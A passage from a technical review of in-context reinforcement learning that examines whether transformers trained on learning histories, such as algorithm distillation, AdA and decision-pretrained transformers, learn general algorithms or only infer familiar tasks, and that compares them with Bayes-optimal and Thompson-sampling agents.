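| Dark Key-to-Door | cells of an invisible key and door, 9 × 9 grid | 50 steps | A3C |
| Watermaze | place of a hidden platform in a 3D pool | 50 steps | DQN |

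UCB is a bandit method that gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. A3C trains an actor-critic agent by running many copies of it in parallel, and DQN is Q-learning with a deep network. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark rooms and 4,000 for the Watermaze, where the agent sees only images.

The transformer never interacted with an environment during training, but it improved with practice in every environment. In the dark rooms it matched the final performance of an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in the Watermaze it came within 13% of that agent's performance.

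The most useful comparison is with expert distillation, which used the same transformer architecture and the same long context but trained only on episodes from sources that had finished learning. In most environments this agent's performance stayed flat or got worse, so a long context was not enough without data that included the sources' progress. Laskin and colleagues also pre-filled the context with play of varying quality from the source's history. The expert-distillation agent roughly maintained the quality of that play, while the algorithm-distillation agent kept improving until it was close to optimal.

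Two further experiments varied the length of the context and the number of training tasks. In a dark room, the first signs of learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. In the key-and-door room, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks.

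### Faster than its source

Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer needed far less experience on a new task than the source did, although the source's final performance was slightly higher. For the parallel sources, they attribute the transformer's faster learning to how the histories were stored. If 100 copies of an agent share what they learn, the record of one copy shows rapid progress because the other 99 contributed to it. A transformer that imitates this record improves at the same rate on its own.

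They obtained a similar gain when the source algorithm ran as a single copy. They trained A3C on 2,048 key-and-door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept only every tenth episode, so each history showed the same progress in 200 episodes. The transformer trained on these shortened histories learned much faster than A3C.

Skipping episodes cannot give a learner information that it has not collected. The transformer could keep up with the shortened histories only because an agent that already knows what kind of room it is in can work out what to do from a few episodes. A3C starts each task without this knowledge, whereas the transformer had it from about 410,000 recorded episodes of other agents' play. The transformer's speed is useful to anyone who has many such rooms to solve, but either explanation would predict it, and task inference predicts it most naturally.

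### Marks's objection

Some readers took the paper as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. The AI researcher Sam Marks had a similar first reaction, but after a closer look he argued publicly that the experiments did not support that conclusion. In his main example, Dark Room, the 81 "tasks" differ only in the position of the goal, and one rewarded episode reveals it. An agent could therefore do well with a much simpler rule: if the context contains an episode that ended in reward, go to where that episode ended, and otherwise wander about. Marks strongly suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, with some refinements, such as playing badly when the context shows bad play.

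Once the rule has found the goal, no general algorithm could collect much more reward. Each episode starts in the centre, no cell is more than eight steps away, and the agent can stay where it is, so it can collect reward for at least 12 of the 20 steps. The height of the learning curve therefore cannot distinguish the rule from a general algorithm.

Marks's rule is still more flexible than a list of stored tasks. A nearest-neighbour agent, which goes to the closest training goal, would stop one cell short of a new goal and earn nothing. Success on held-out goals is therefore evidence against pure retrieval. But it is also consistent with a stored plan in which only the goal's position varies and the latest reward determines that position.

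The same objection applies to the key-and-door room if the plan has two blanks, one for the key's position and one for the door's. Most combinations of key and door positions were new at test, but the individual positions were not. With 2,000 training tasks and 81 cells, each cell would have held the key and the door about 25 times each.

Marks also suggested why expert distillation failed. An expert reaches the goal in every episode, so its records contain no unrewarded episodes from which a transformer could learn to look elsewhere. He guessed that the resulting agent picks some goal from its training data and keeps returning to it, whatever reward it gets. Laskin and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that the agent has to explore at test time but never saw exploration in training. The failure therefore shows that the data must contain unsuccessful play, but not that the successful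 agent learned a general algorithm from that data.

Marks's objection is harder to apply to the bandit experiment. In training, the reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and at test it lay under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. Algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did poorly. The algorithm distillation transformer had evidently learned more than a preference for odd arms. But UCB treats all arms alike, so a good imitation of it should too, whereas RL²'s training rewarded exploiting the pattern. Training also included some rewards under even arms, so the test changed how often each case came up but not the structure of the task.

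### The replies

One reply to Marks agreed that the tasks were narrow but pointed out that later work could widen them, and that some algorithm distillation might be happening even if a simpler explanation was available. Marks answered that context length was a deeper obstacle, because an agent can learn only from what its context still holds. A few episodes are enough when one success reveals the whole solution, but not in a large, highly random environment, where the agent has to estimate probabilities from many observations.

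Another participant was not surprised by the results and thought they shouldn't change anyone's views much, since a model that can imitate agents should also be able to roughly imitate a learning agent. Someone else pointed to the Watermaze, which has image observations and looks less trivial. Marks complained that the paper was vague about its context lengths and estimated from the graphs that the Watermaze context held one or two episodes. If he is right, an agent there also has little information beyond its latest success.

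One question in the thread was why the transformer is "so bad at pretending to be bad", since a faithful imitation of A3C should improve as slowly as A3C does. One suggestion was that copying the previous successful run is so easy that it dominates the predictions. The mix of data may help explain this. Each source ran until it converged, and the transformer sees only a short stretch at a time. An episode that reaches the goal therefore usually comes from late in training, and the next episode usually reaches it too. The best prediction after one success is then competent play, even though the source needed many successes to learn it.

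### Tests that separate the two explanations

Marks said he would change his mind if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn, from its context alone, a task such as collecting keys and opening boxes. The key-and-door room is a small version of such a task. Suppose a Dark Room agent finds the key and then the door by luck. If it followed Marks's rule, it would go straight to the door in the next episode, get nothing because it lacked the key, and repeat the mistake until the lucky episode left its context. A general learner would learn to fetch the key first. Success would be strong evidence of general learning, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a network may fail when rewards arrive in an unfamiliar order even if its rule is fairly broad.

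Random rewards test whether the agent weighs evidence. For example, one cell might give a reward with probability 0.6 per episode and another with probability 0.3. An agent that returns to the place of its last reward may settle on the worse cell, while one that keeps averages will move to the better one. As Marks points out, the context has to be long enough for this. If it holds only four episodes, two at each cell, an agent that correctly compares the totals and chooses at random when they are equal still picks the better cell only 72% of the time.

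A moving goal can reveal whether an agent is following the simple rule of returning to the last rewarded position. If the goal shifts one cell to the right after every episode, an agent that follows this rule is always one cell behind. An agent that passed this test would have learned a pattern in time. A3C itself would not do that, so failure would not show that the distillation had gone wrong. A goal that moves only once is less informative, since any agent that responds to missing rewards will eventually leave the old position.

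An experimenter can also remove everything from the context except one rewarded episode. An agent that follows Marks's rule should play as well as before, because the rule needs only that episode, whereas an agent that combines evidence from several episodes should get worse. Laskin and colleagues tested shorter contexts, but their experiment doesn't show which kind of agent they had. They trained a separate transformer for each context length, and the context slid forward as the agent moved. If the context holds exactly 50 steps and each episode lasts 50 steps, an agent on step 11 can no longer see the first ten steps of the previous episode, so if it found the key there, it loses that information. Even Marks's rule therefore works better with room for two episodes than for one.

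Another test is to count how often an agent in Dark Room revisits cells before its first reward, and recordings of existing agents would be enough to do this. An agent that remembers where it has been can search new cells instead of repeatedly returning to old ones, as a wandering agent will, so the count would show whether the agent uses its unrewarded episodes.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

A much larger collection of tasks makes it less plausible from the start that an agent is recalling stored solutions. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees from a first-person view. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple pyramid appears.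 When some or all of the rules are hidden, the agent has to discover them by experiment.

The task generator works backwards from the goal. It draws a goal at random and adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. Then it adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead ends, rules that use up objects and can make the task impossible. Bauer and colleagues estimate that at least 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible. Their main training pool held 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

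The agent gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, it got one to six attempts at each task. The network is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps, and the main single-player version has 353 million parameters in total. Its memory reached back about 1,800 steps, enough for at least six attempts. A reinforcement learning algorithm called Muesli trained the network for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of game time. For the first four billion steps, the network also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, previously trained agent.

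Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a curriculum selected among them. It kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent still predicted future reward poorly in its last attempt, and the agent often trained on these. The last attempt matters because large errors early in a lifetime may just reflect exploration. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly.

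Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the generator, with games and worlds that were absent from training. They divided each score by that of a copy of AdA whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA matched this copy, which may itself be imperfect. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA scored higher on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. The second attempt brought the biggest gain, and scores kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice the number in any training lifetime.

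They also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Both improved at similar rates. One task was to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, and another destroys the objects needed. AdA tried various combinations in its first attempts, and after finding the right one, it repeated it more and more efficiently. Marks's rule would fail here, because going to the place of the last reward does not bring back the cube.

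However, a slightly richer rule might work well. Every attempt starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces. An agent could try combinations until one earns a reward, then repeat the actions that led to it, taking fewer detours each time. This is a useful way to learn, but it suits a world that resets exactly.

### What memory and scale contributed

Bauer and colleagues tested whether AdA uses more than its latest attempt by training agents on lifetimes of up to 24 attempts and extending their memory to 7,200 steps. The standard agents had stopped improving after about 13 attempts, but the new ones kept improving for over 30 minutes of play. Bauer and colleagues conclude that AdA combines knowledge from many attempts.

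The result supports this conclusion but does not prove it. Most of the gain came from training on longer lifetimes, and lengthening the memory alone brought no gain. In another experiment, more memory also improved scores on lifetimes of five attempts, which already fit in the shorter memory. Extra memory can therefore help for reasons other than access to older attempts. A direct test would delete all but the latest attempt from a trained agent's memory, or replace the older attempts with attempts at another task.

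Adaptation in XLand depended heavily on the type of memory. A plain GRU hardly adapted, but adding attention over its earlier activations recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. Larger transformers also scored higher, across a range of 6 million to 265 million parameters (excluding the input and output networks), and their advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Variety in training mattered too. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, especially when the agents were larger or the tasks were those with the lowest scores. Bauer and colleagues suspect that large models overfit to the smaller pool. When they replaced the varied worlds with a single empty room, models beyond 42 million transformer parameters got worse on new tasks, although the number of tasks was the same. The two sets of agents had learned from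 different teachers at the start, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the regression experiments, where training on a fixed set of tasks eventually favoured memorising over general solutions.

AdA scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt in total or eight, even though it receives the number of remaining attempts as an input. This is evidence against AdA having learned a complete learning algorithm. A learner that plans ahead would sometimes give up reward in the first of eight attempts to gain information, as the network of Wang and colleagues did when it sampled the eleventh arm. Bauer and colleagues note that such sacrifices may never increase total reward in XLand, or that discounting future rewards may have discouraged AdA from making them.

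### How new the held-out tasks were

A task counts as held out if it was not in the training set. This is a weak condition in a space of 10⁴⁰ tasks, because almost any randomly drawn task will be new. Its parts will still be familiar, since the generator uses the same four shapes, three colours and small set of conditions for training and testing. Bauer and colleagues count seven kinds of condition, which allow roughly 1,000 goals when combined with two objects from twelve types. With 500,000 games in the training pool, each goal would have appeared in about 500 of them, so a test task is new only in its combination of goal, rules and world.

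No network could store a solution for each combination, so AdA must assemble its behaviour from smaller pieces. Its weights can still contain the general form of every task, which is that objects combine under some condition, some combinations are traps, and the right chain leads to the goal. Adapting then means finding out what particular combinations of objects do. This involves much more learning than recognising one of 81 goals does, but much less than an unfamiliar kind of environment would require.

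One hand-written task, Spacer Tool, partly shows where the boundary lies. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. People solved the task, but AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues explain that using one object as a tool to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA generally did better after watching a demonstration in its first attempt, although it had never seen one in training. But early trials with human demonstrators confirmed that demonstrations could not make up for gaps in its training tasks.

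One failed task is little evidence, and physical control may have been part of the difficulty. A systematic test would order new tasks by their distance from training, for instance by how rarely the generator produces the step each task requires, and plot improvement against that distance. Hoppmann and Scholz note more generally that, without exact definitions and measures, it is hard to judge how far the abilities of large agents amount to genuine meta-learning.

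### Larger collections of tasks since 2023

Many later studies describe their test tasks as "unseen", but how much these tasks differ from the training tasks varies widely. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the field's aim without setting a minimum difference. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), one experiment used 80 of 100 goals for training and the other 20 for testing. In another, a simulated robot had to move at a given speed, with 35 target speeds for training and 5 for testing. If the 35 speeds were evenly spaced and the new ones lay between them, an agent that simply adopted the nearest training speed would miss its target by at most 1.5% of the range. An agent could therefore do well on such a test using only the simplest task inference.

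The survey by Moeini and colleagues shows that evidence of success quickly becomes scarce as test tasks differ more from training tasks. Many agents find new goal positions in a dark room. Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, is a harder test, with 45 task categories for training and 5 others for testing, such as a new kind of handle or lid. But the successes the survey reports on Meta-World are on variations within the 45 training categories. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, agents have struggled with games left out of training, especially without an expert's recording in the context.

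The survey's most striking case of transfer is a 2023 agent by Kirsch and colleagues. After training on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, it could solve Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Kirsch and colleagues had multiplied their training tasks by scrambling the observations and actions with random projections. The same number could mean something different in each task, so a stored solution was of little use, and the network had to infer from its context what its inputs meant and what its actions did. This suggests that the design of the training tasks, and not only their number, can push an agent towards a more general rule. Moeini and colleagues still consider it an open question why newer agents generalise better.

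*Vintix* (2025) applied algorithm distillation to several domains at once. It approximated full learning histories instead of saving them, adding noise to an agent's actions and gradually reducing it so that the agent seemed to improve. The model corrected itself on its training tasks until it matched the agents it had imitated. The paper reports only preliminary evidence that the model adapts to tasks with altered parameters.

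A year later, *Vintix II* (2026) described the performance of such large-scale distillation on unseen tasks as limited. It instead trained a transformer to predict good actions from a set of past steps, and used a new method for producing continuous actions. The tasks included robot movement and manipulation, heating and cooling control, and driving. The paper reports substantially better results on unseen tasks than earlier models of this type.

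Better performance on "unseen" tasks after training on a broader collection is progress, but it could come from a more general learning rule or from greater overlap with the training tasks. A broader collection is more likely to include a close relative of a new task, so an agent can improve without any change in how it learns. To separate the two explanations, one could train two agents on equally large collections, one of which excludes every task from the test domain. If both agents improved with experience in that domain, a general learning rule would be the better explanation. If only the agent trained on related tasks improved, it was probably recognising them.

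## Comparing the learned rule with known algorithms

For a small bandit problem, an experimenter can write down how an ideal learner would behave, which nobody can do for a world as large as XLand. The experimenter can then run a known algorithm alongside the network, check whether the two make similar choices, and look in the network's memory state for the quantities the algorithm uses.

### Comparing actions on the same histories

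The comparison replays the same histories to the agent and a known algorithm, as was done with two checkpoints. It needs histories after which the candidate algorithms would choose different actions, and most histories don't distinguish them. For example, after nine wins on one arm and nine losses on the other, almost any bandit algorithm pulls the winning arm.

In an earlier example, arm A has 10 wins and 9 losses, and the agent has never tried arm B. The table shows how likely each of four algorithms is to pull B when given the number of pulls remaining.

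| Algorithm | Two pulls left | One pull left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 0 | 0 |
| UCB1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1 | 0 |

UCB1 tries every arm once before it applies its formula. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls B only if a later pull remains to use the result. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, acts on random draws from the posterior, so it pulls each arm with the probability that that arm is best. For B, with a uniform prior, that probability is 1 − 11/21, or about 0.48, however many pulls remain.

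Thompson sampling explores whenever the best arm is uncertain, while the Bayes-optimal policy explores only when it expects to gain more reward later than it gives up now. With two pulls left, Thompson sampling earns an average reward of 1.044 and the Bayes-optimal policy 1.095. The gap is much wider in the bandit where an eleventh arm reveals which of the other ten gives a reward of 5. The eleventh arm is never the best, so Thompson sampling never pulls it and earns only about half as much as the best strategy.

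### Why training should favour the Bayes-optimal policy

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network trained on many tasks should behave as if it applied Bayes' rule, although nobody programs the rule into it. Prediction is the simplest case. Suppose a training program picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. It tosses the chosen coin twice and trains the network to predict the second toss from the first.

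In 1,000 lifetimes, the first toss is heads about 100 times with the first coin and 400 times with the second. In those 500 lifetimes, the second toss is heads about 20 + 320 = 340 times. The network's input does not identify the coin, so its prediction must be the same in all 500. The prediction with the lowest average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome) is 340/500, or 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number: after one head, the probability that the coin is the second one is 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

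*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* includes a short proof of the general result, which Aitchison published in 1975. If p is the Bayesian prediction and r is any other, the average loss of r exceeds that of p by Σ p log(p/r), averaged over histories. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

The argument carries over to reward. The agent's actions depend on its history and not directly on the hidden task, so once the history is fixed, only the rewards in it are evidence about the task. Among all the training lifetimes that reach a given history, each task therefore appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The average return after an action is the return a Bayesian would expect from it. For a bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, the value of pulling arm a under the best policy is

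Q(a | counts) = Σᵣ p(r | counts) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′ | updated counts)],

where the counts are the wins and losses on each arm and Q is zero after the last pull. The outer loop never solves this equation, but the policy with the highest average return, which it searches for, is the one the equation describes.

A different training signal leads to a different algorithm. Suppose a network is trained to predict, from each history, which arm is truly best in that task. Its loss is lowest when it assigns each arm the posterior probability of being best. If it then samples its action from these probabilities, it performs Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues therefore give separate training methods, using reward for Bayes-optimal agents and expert action labels for Thompson samplers. How a network was trained is thus a good guide to which candidate algorithm to test first.

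The training objective is only a guide to the rule an agent learns, since training may not reach the optimum. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained some agents on a three-armed bandit with an objective that counted only the current episode's reward, which gave them no incentive to gather information for later episodes. The trained agents still chose randomly at first and more consistently as they gained experience, and they earned about as much as agents trained with a longer horizon. Some of the randomness may be harmless, because the arms start out tied and any choice among tied arms is optimal. Comparing the agents' choices with the arms' posterior means would show how often they pulled an arm with a clearly lower mean than another.

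### Sufficient statistics

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps all of the history's information about the task. If an arm wins with probability p, the probability of a particular sequence of w wins and l losses on it is pʷ(1 − p)ˡ. This probability doesn't depend on the order of the results, so the counts of wins and losses on each arm are sufficient. The 1,048,576 possible records of ten pulls on a two-armed bandit reduce to 286 sets of counts. When rewards are normally distributed with known variance, the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm are sufficient.

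According to the theory of Ortega and colleagues, the network's memory should come to work as a state machine. Each state stands for a value of the sufficient statistic, and each new result moves the machine to the next state. In the coin example, each state would stand for the numbers of heads and tails so far.

All four algorithms in the table can run on the same counts. They differ only in how they turn counts into an action, so finding the counts in a network's memory does not identify its algorithm. Matching actions do not show what the memory contains either, because an agent could store every result in order and still base its choices only on the counts.

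### The simulation test

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared both actions and memory states, using a definition of simulation from computer science. A machine M simulates a machine N if some function φ maps every state of N to a state of M so that, when the machines start in matching states and receive the same inputs, their states continue to match and they give the same outputs. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

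Two agents can make the same choices even if only one simulates the other. Suppose one agent stores win and loss counts, and another stores the full ordered list of results and counts them before each choice. Their choices are always the same. Lists can be translated into counts, and the translation stays correct as new results arrive, so the counting agent simulates the list-keeping agent. The list-keeping agent does not simulate the counting agent, because two wins and one loss on an arm correspond to three different lists, and a function from counts to lists can return only one of them.

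Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTM networks on 14 tasks of 20 steps each, with ten networks per task. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss or a number drawn from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 1 or 0 and two with rewards drawn from a bell curve. Training lasted 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits. The memory state contained 64 numbers in the prediction networks and 512 in the bandit networks.

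In the prediction tasks, behaviour was compared using the KL divergence between the trained network's predictions and the Bayes-optimal agent's, summed over each lifetime. In bandits, where several policies can be optimal, the comparison used average total reward. By these measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. Training runs that behaved differently early on also converged to nearly the same behaviour.

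The bandit comparison is the less demanding of the two. An agent that chooses the wrong arm in the two-pull example loses only about 0.05 of a reward, so it could follow a different rule on many close decisions and still earn almost the same total. The reference agent also used the Gittins index, which may earn slightly less than the optimal strategy over 20 pulls.

The comparison of memory states had four steps.

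1. Both agents received the same inputs. In the bandits, these were pulls and rewards recorded from the trained network.
2. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the network's state to the few directions in which it varied most, using as many directions as the sufficient statistic has numbers (between two and four).
3. They trained a small separate network, φ, on 500 lifetimes to translate one agent's states into the other's.
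4. On 500 new lifetimes, they measured how far the translated states were from the true ones. They also put each translated state into the receiving agent and compared its output with that of the original agent.

When Mikulik and colleagues translated the trained networks' states into those of the Bayes-optimal agent, the states matched closely in almost all cases and the outputs differed little. When they translated in the opposite direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. They think the networks' summaries are sufficient but not minimal. The training objective doesn't reward a network for discarding the order of flips, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may leave it in two different states, as in the list-keeping agent, even though they leave the Bayes-optimal predictor in the same state.

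The procedure may have added to the error. To put a translated state into the LSTM, Mikulik and colleagues set all but the first few directions to their average values. Those other directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained networks' states, so the LSTM may have had to act from states it never normally enters.

Untrained networks served as a control, and in the bandits their states were often as easy to translate as those of trained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to turn every history into a distinct pattern of activity, and φ can compute the counts itself from that pattern. A good translation of states is therefore weak evidence on its own, for the same reason that a successful probe is. The output comparison is needed to check that the network also acts on the information as the algorithm would.

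Mikulik and colleagues conclude that meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents are approximately equivalent in structure once training has converged. They chose tasks whose optimal solutions can be computed. In harder tasks, they caution, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not find it. It also becomes difficult to cover enough of the possible histories.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the test to a wider range of small tasks. These included bandits whose payouts change over time and the Tiger task, in which an agent can give up some reward to listen before it chooses between a door that hides treasure and one that hides a tiger. They compared RL² with an agent whose memory network was trained only to predict the next observation and reward,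 while a separate network learned to act on its output. The second agent's memory was closer to the Bayes-optimal states, even on tasks where both agents acted optimally.

In Kuo and colleagues' version of the eleven-armed bandit, only the agent with the predictive memory learned the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues' network had learned to use the informative arm in the original task, but Kuo and colleagues consider their version harder because it lacks the original's structured feedback. RL² training fell short of the optimum, as it did in Duan and colleagues' hardest bandits, even though the optimal policy here is simple to state.

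### Is a transformer a posterior sampler?

A transformer can always recover the counts from its context, but its choices may also depend on other information there. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPT learns to predict the best arm from a record of pulls and rewards. By the argument about labels above, it should become a Thompson sampler if the network is sufficiently expressive and the data unlimited.

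Chen and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms and up to 500 pulls, one with normally distributed rewards and the other with rewards of 0 or 1. The third had up to 200 pulls and ten arms, whose average rewards all depended on the same two hidden numbers. Training used 80,000 sampled bandits of each five-armed kind and 800,000 of the third. Besides DPT, they tested two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling to predict the next pull and its reward.

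Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet. One is that the sampler gives the same action probabilities for any two contexts with the same sufficient statistic. They checked this by sorting each context from lowest to highest reward, or by replacing an arm's rewards with random values that had the same average. Using 5,000 contexts per test, they compared the average action probabilities before and after the change. All three models failed every test.

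The second condition is the martingale property. If a sampler generates imagined further pulls and rewards from its own predictions, its action probabilities will rise in some continuations and fall in others, but their average should not change. In the example with 10 wins and 9 losses on A, the probability that B is best is 10/21. An imagined pull of B wins half the time, which raises this probability to 15/21, and loses half the time, which lowers it to 5/21, so the average is still 10/21.

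DPT′ failed all its martingale tests. GDPT failed all of them in the bandits with bell-shaped rewards and in those with shared hidden numbers, and passed only two in the bandits with rewards of 1 and 0 (p = 0.099 and 0.094). But in the bandits with bell-shaped rewards, GDPT's losses relative to the best arm closely followed those of Thompson sampling. Similar performance is therefore poor evidence that a network and an algorithm follow the same rule.

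The result for DPT′ is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect version would probably fail. DPT′ predicts an arm's reward assuming that arm is the best. In the example, a pull of B wins with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.75 if B is known to be the better arm. If the model adds these inflated rewards to its context as though they came from ordinary pulls, the average probability of choosing B rises from 0.48 to 0.53 after one imagined pull. GDPT avoids this problem by learning to predict the rewards of ordinary pulls, so its failures are stronger evidence.

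The tests of the first condition used unusual contexts. A record of several hundred rewards in ascending order would almost never arise in training, and in the bandits with bell-shaped rewards, the replacement values were nearly twice as spread out as real rewards. An exact posterior sampler would ignore both changes, so the failures show that the models are not exact samplers. But a network could be close to Thompson sampling on realistic histories and still deviate from it on these. One could instead shuffle contexts from a random policy, which keeps them realistic, and measure the average absolute change in each action probability, so that increases and decreases do not cancel out.

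The p-values, many below 10⁻³⁰⁰, also measure how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With 5,000 contexts, if the change in an arm's probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, an average change of only 0.003 gives a p-value of about 0.00002. Comparing the action distributions with those of Thompson sampling measures the size of the difference more directly, and this comparison still showed a gap even when performance was close.

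Chen and colleagues also trained versions of DPT and DPT′ whose output does not depend on the order of the context. Sorting no longer had any effect, but these versions still failed when the rewards were replaced, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the departures. Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs may seem closer to the theory partly because their performance on bandits was measured by total reward, which would not have revealed such departures. The two studies also used different networks, training signals and lifetime lengths.

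### Using a match to predict behaviour on new tasks

An algorithm that matches a network on the tested tasks starts from a prior, which is a set of assumptions about tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the activations of such a network as collecting sufficient statistics for rapid task inference. A close match to the Bayes-optimal agent is therefore evidence that the network infers tasks very well within the training distribution, but it gives no reason to expect the network to learn more generally.

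The matched algorithm also predicts how the network will behave on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a network trained on two-armed bandits whose win probabilities always sum to one, and it matches the Bayes-optimal agent for them. It is then tested on arms that win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. If its first pulls are on the 0.8 arm and mostly win, the algorithm infers that the other arm wins only about 20% of the time and never tries it. A network following this algorithm would therefore miss the better arm.

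A network that follows a known algorithm on familiar tasks may stop following it elsewhere. Bayes' rule specifies a response to any history that the prior allows, including histories too rare to have shaped the network's weights. Ortega and colleagues caution about inputs absent from training and sequences longer than those used in training. In the examples that Mikulik and colleagues plotted, networks trained on 20 steps still behaved well at 30, but this is only a modest extension of familiar tasks.

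Replaying the new histories through both the network and the algorithm can distinguish these two failures. If their choices still agree, the poor result comes from the prior, and training on bandits with unrelated arms should help. If they disagree, the network is using some other rule on these histories, and the earlier match does not predict what it will do next.

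## Reading the adaptation rule out of a transformer's activations

A network may make the same choices as a known algorithm on every test history but compute them differently. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) point out in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that good task performance alone does not reveal which algorithm a network uses. Researchers can learn more by examining the network's internal computations. Transformers suit this work because their context is a list of separate entries, and an experimenter can inspect one entry or hide it from one part of the network.

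A transformer represents each item in its input, called a token, as a vector. In the agents below, a token usually holds one transition (a state, an action, the next state and the reward). An attention layer multiplies each token by trained matrices to produce three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value (unrelated to the value of a state). To update a token, the layer scores each token it may attend to by taking the dot product of the query of the token being updated and the other token's key. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer then adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the token. The next layer works on the updated tokens, so a token can come to hold results computed from many others.

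### Decision-pretrained transformers

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), the model that later failed Chen and colleagues' tests for exact posterior sampling. For each training example, a program draws a task, collects a dataset D of transitions from it, and picks a query state. The label is the optimal action a* in that state, which the programmer has to be able to compute. Training minimises

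−Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s_query, Dⱼ),

where M_θ gives the model's action probabilities and Dⱼ contains the first j transitions of the dataset. After training, the weights stay fixed. The model can act on an existing record of a new task, or start with an empty record and add its own episodes as it plays.

The labels specify what to do in each state but not how to infer this from the transitions. In algorithm distillation, by contrast, the transformer copies the successive actions of a particular learner. Given a fixed record of pulls on a five-armed bandit, DPT chose arms about as well as Thompson sampling. It also explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms when it gathered its own data, although it was never trained to explore. It explores because it samples its actions from its predictions, as Thompson sampling does.

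### Two kinds of maze

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained small DPTs, with three layers and 512 numbers per token, to find a reward in two kinds of environment. One was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in one cell, and the other was a seven-level tree maze in which each junction leads to two further positions and the reward lies at a dead end. Each position had a random code of ten numbers that changed with every task, so the model had to infer from the recorded transitions which code belonged where. These transitions came from a random walk modified to mimic a few habits of exploring animals, so the experiments test only how the model uses experience it is given.

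The test grids had new codes and only two goal cells, both absent from training. In the tree mazes, the model trained on incomplete trees and was tested on the full tree of 127 positions.

In the grids, the model earned close to the maximum return once the walk had reached the reward a single time, even from cells at least six steps away. Fang and Rajan also trained two Q-learning agents to convergence on the same records, one using a table and the other a deep network, and both did worse. They call this gap expected because the transformer's weights already held knowledge from many similar rooms, while the Q-learners started with none.

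The tree mazes give a more specific reason. The tabular agent did about as well as the transformer from positions the walk had visited before finding the reward, but worse from positions the walk reached only after its last reward. Q-learning passes value backwards along recorded transitions, and a walk leading away from the reward contains no steps towards it. The transformer could apparently infer how to reverse a recorded step.

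The model also took shortcuts. Fang and Rajan showed it a roundabout path to the reward in a grid, testing two such paths with 100 sets of codes each. It took the shortest route in over 60% of these tests, against 2% by chance, and often crossed cells that were missing from the record. Every grid in training had the same layout, so the weights could encode that the room was a grid, and the model needed the context only to work out where each unfamiliar code belonged in it.

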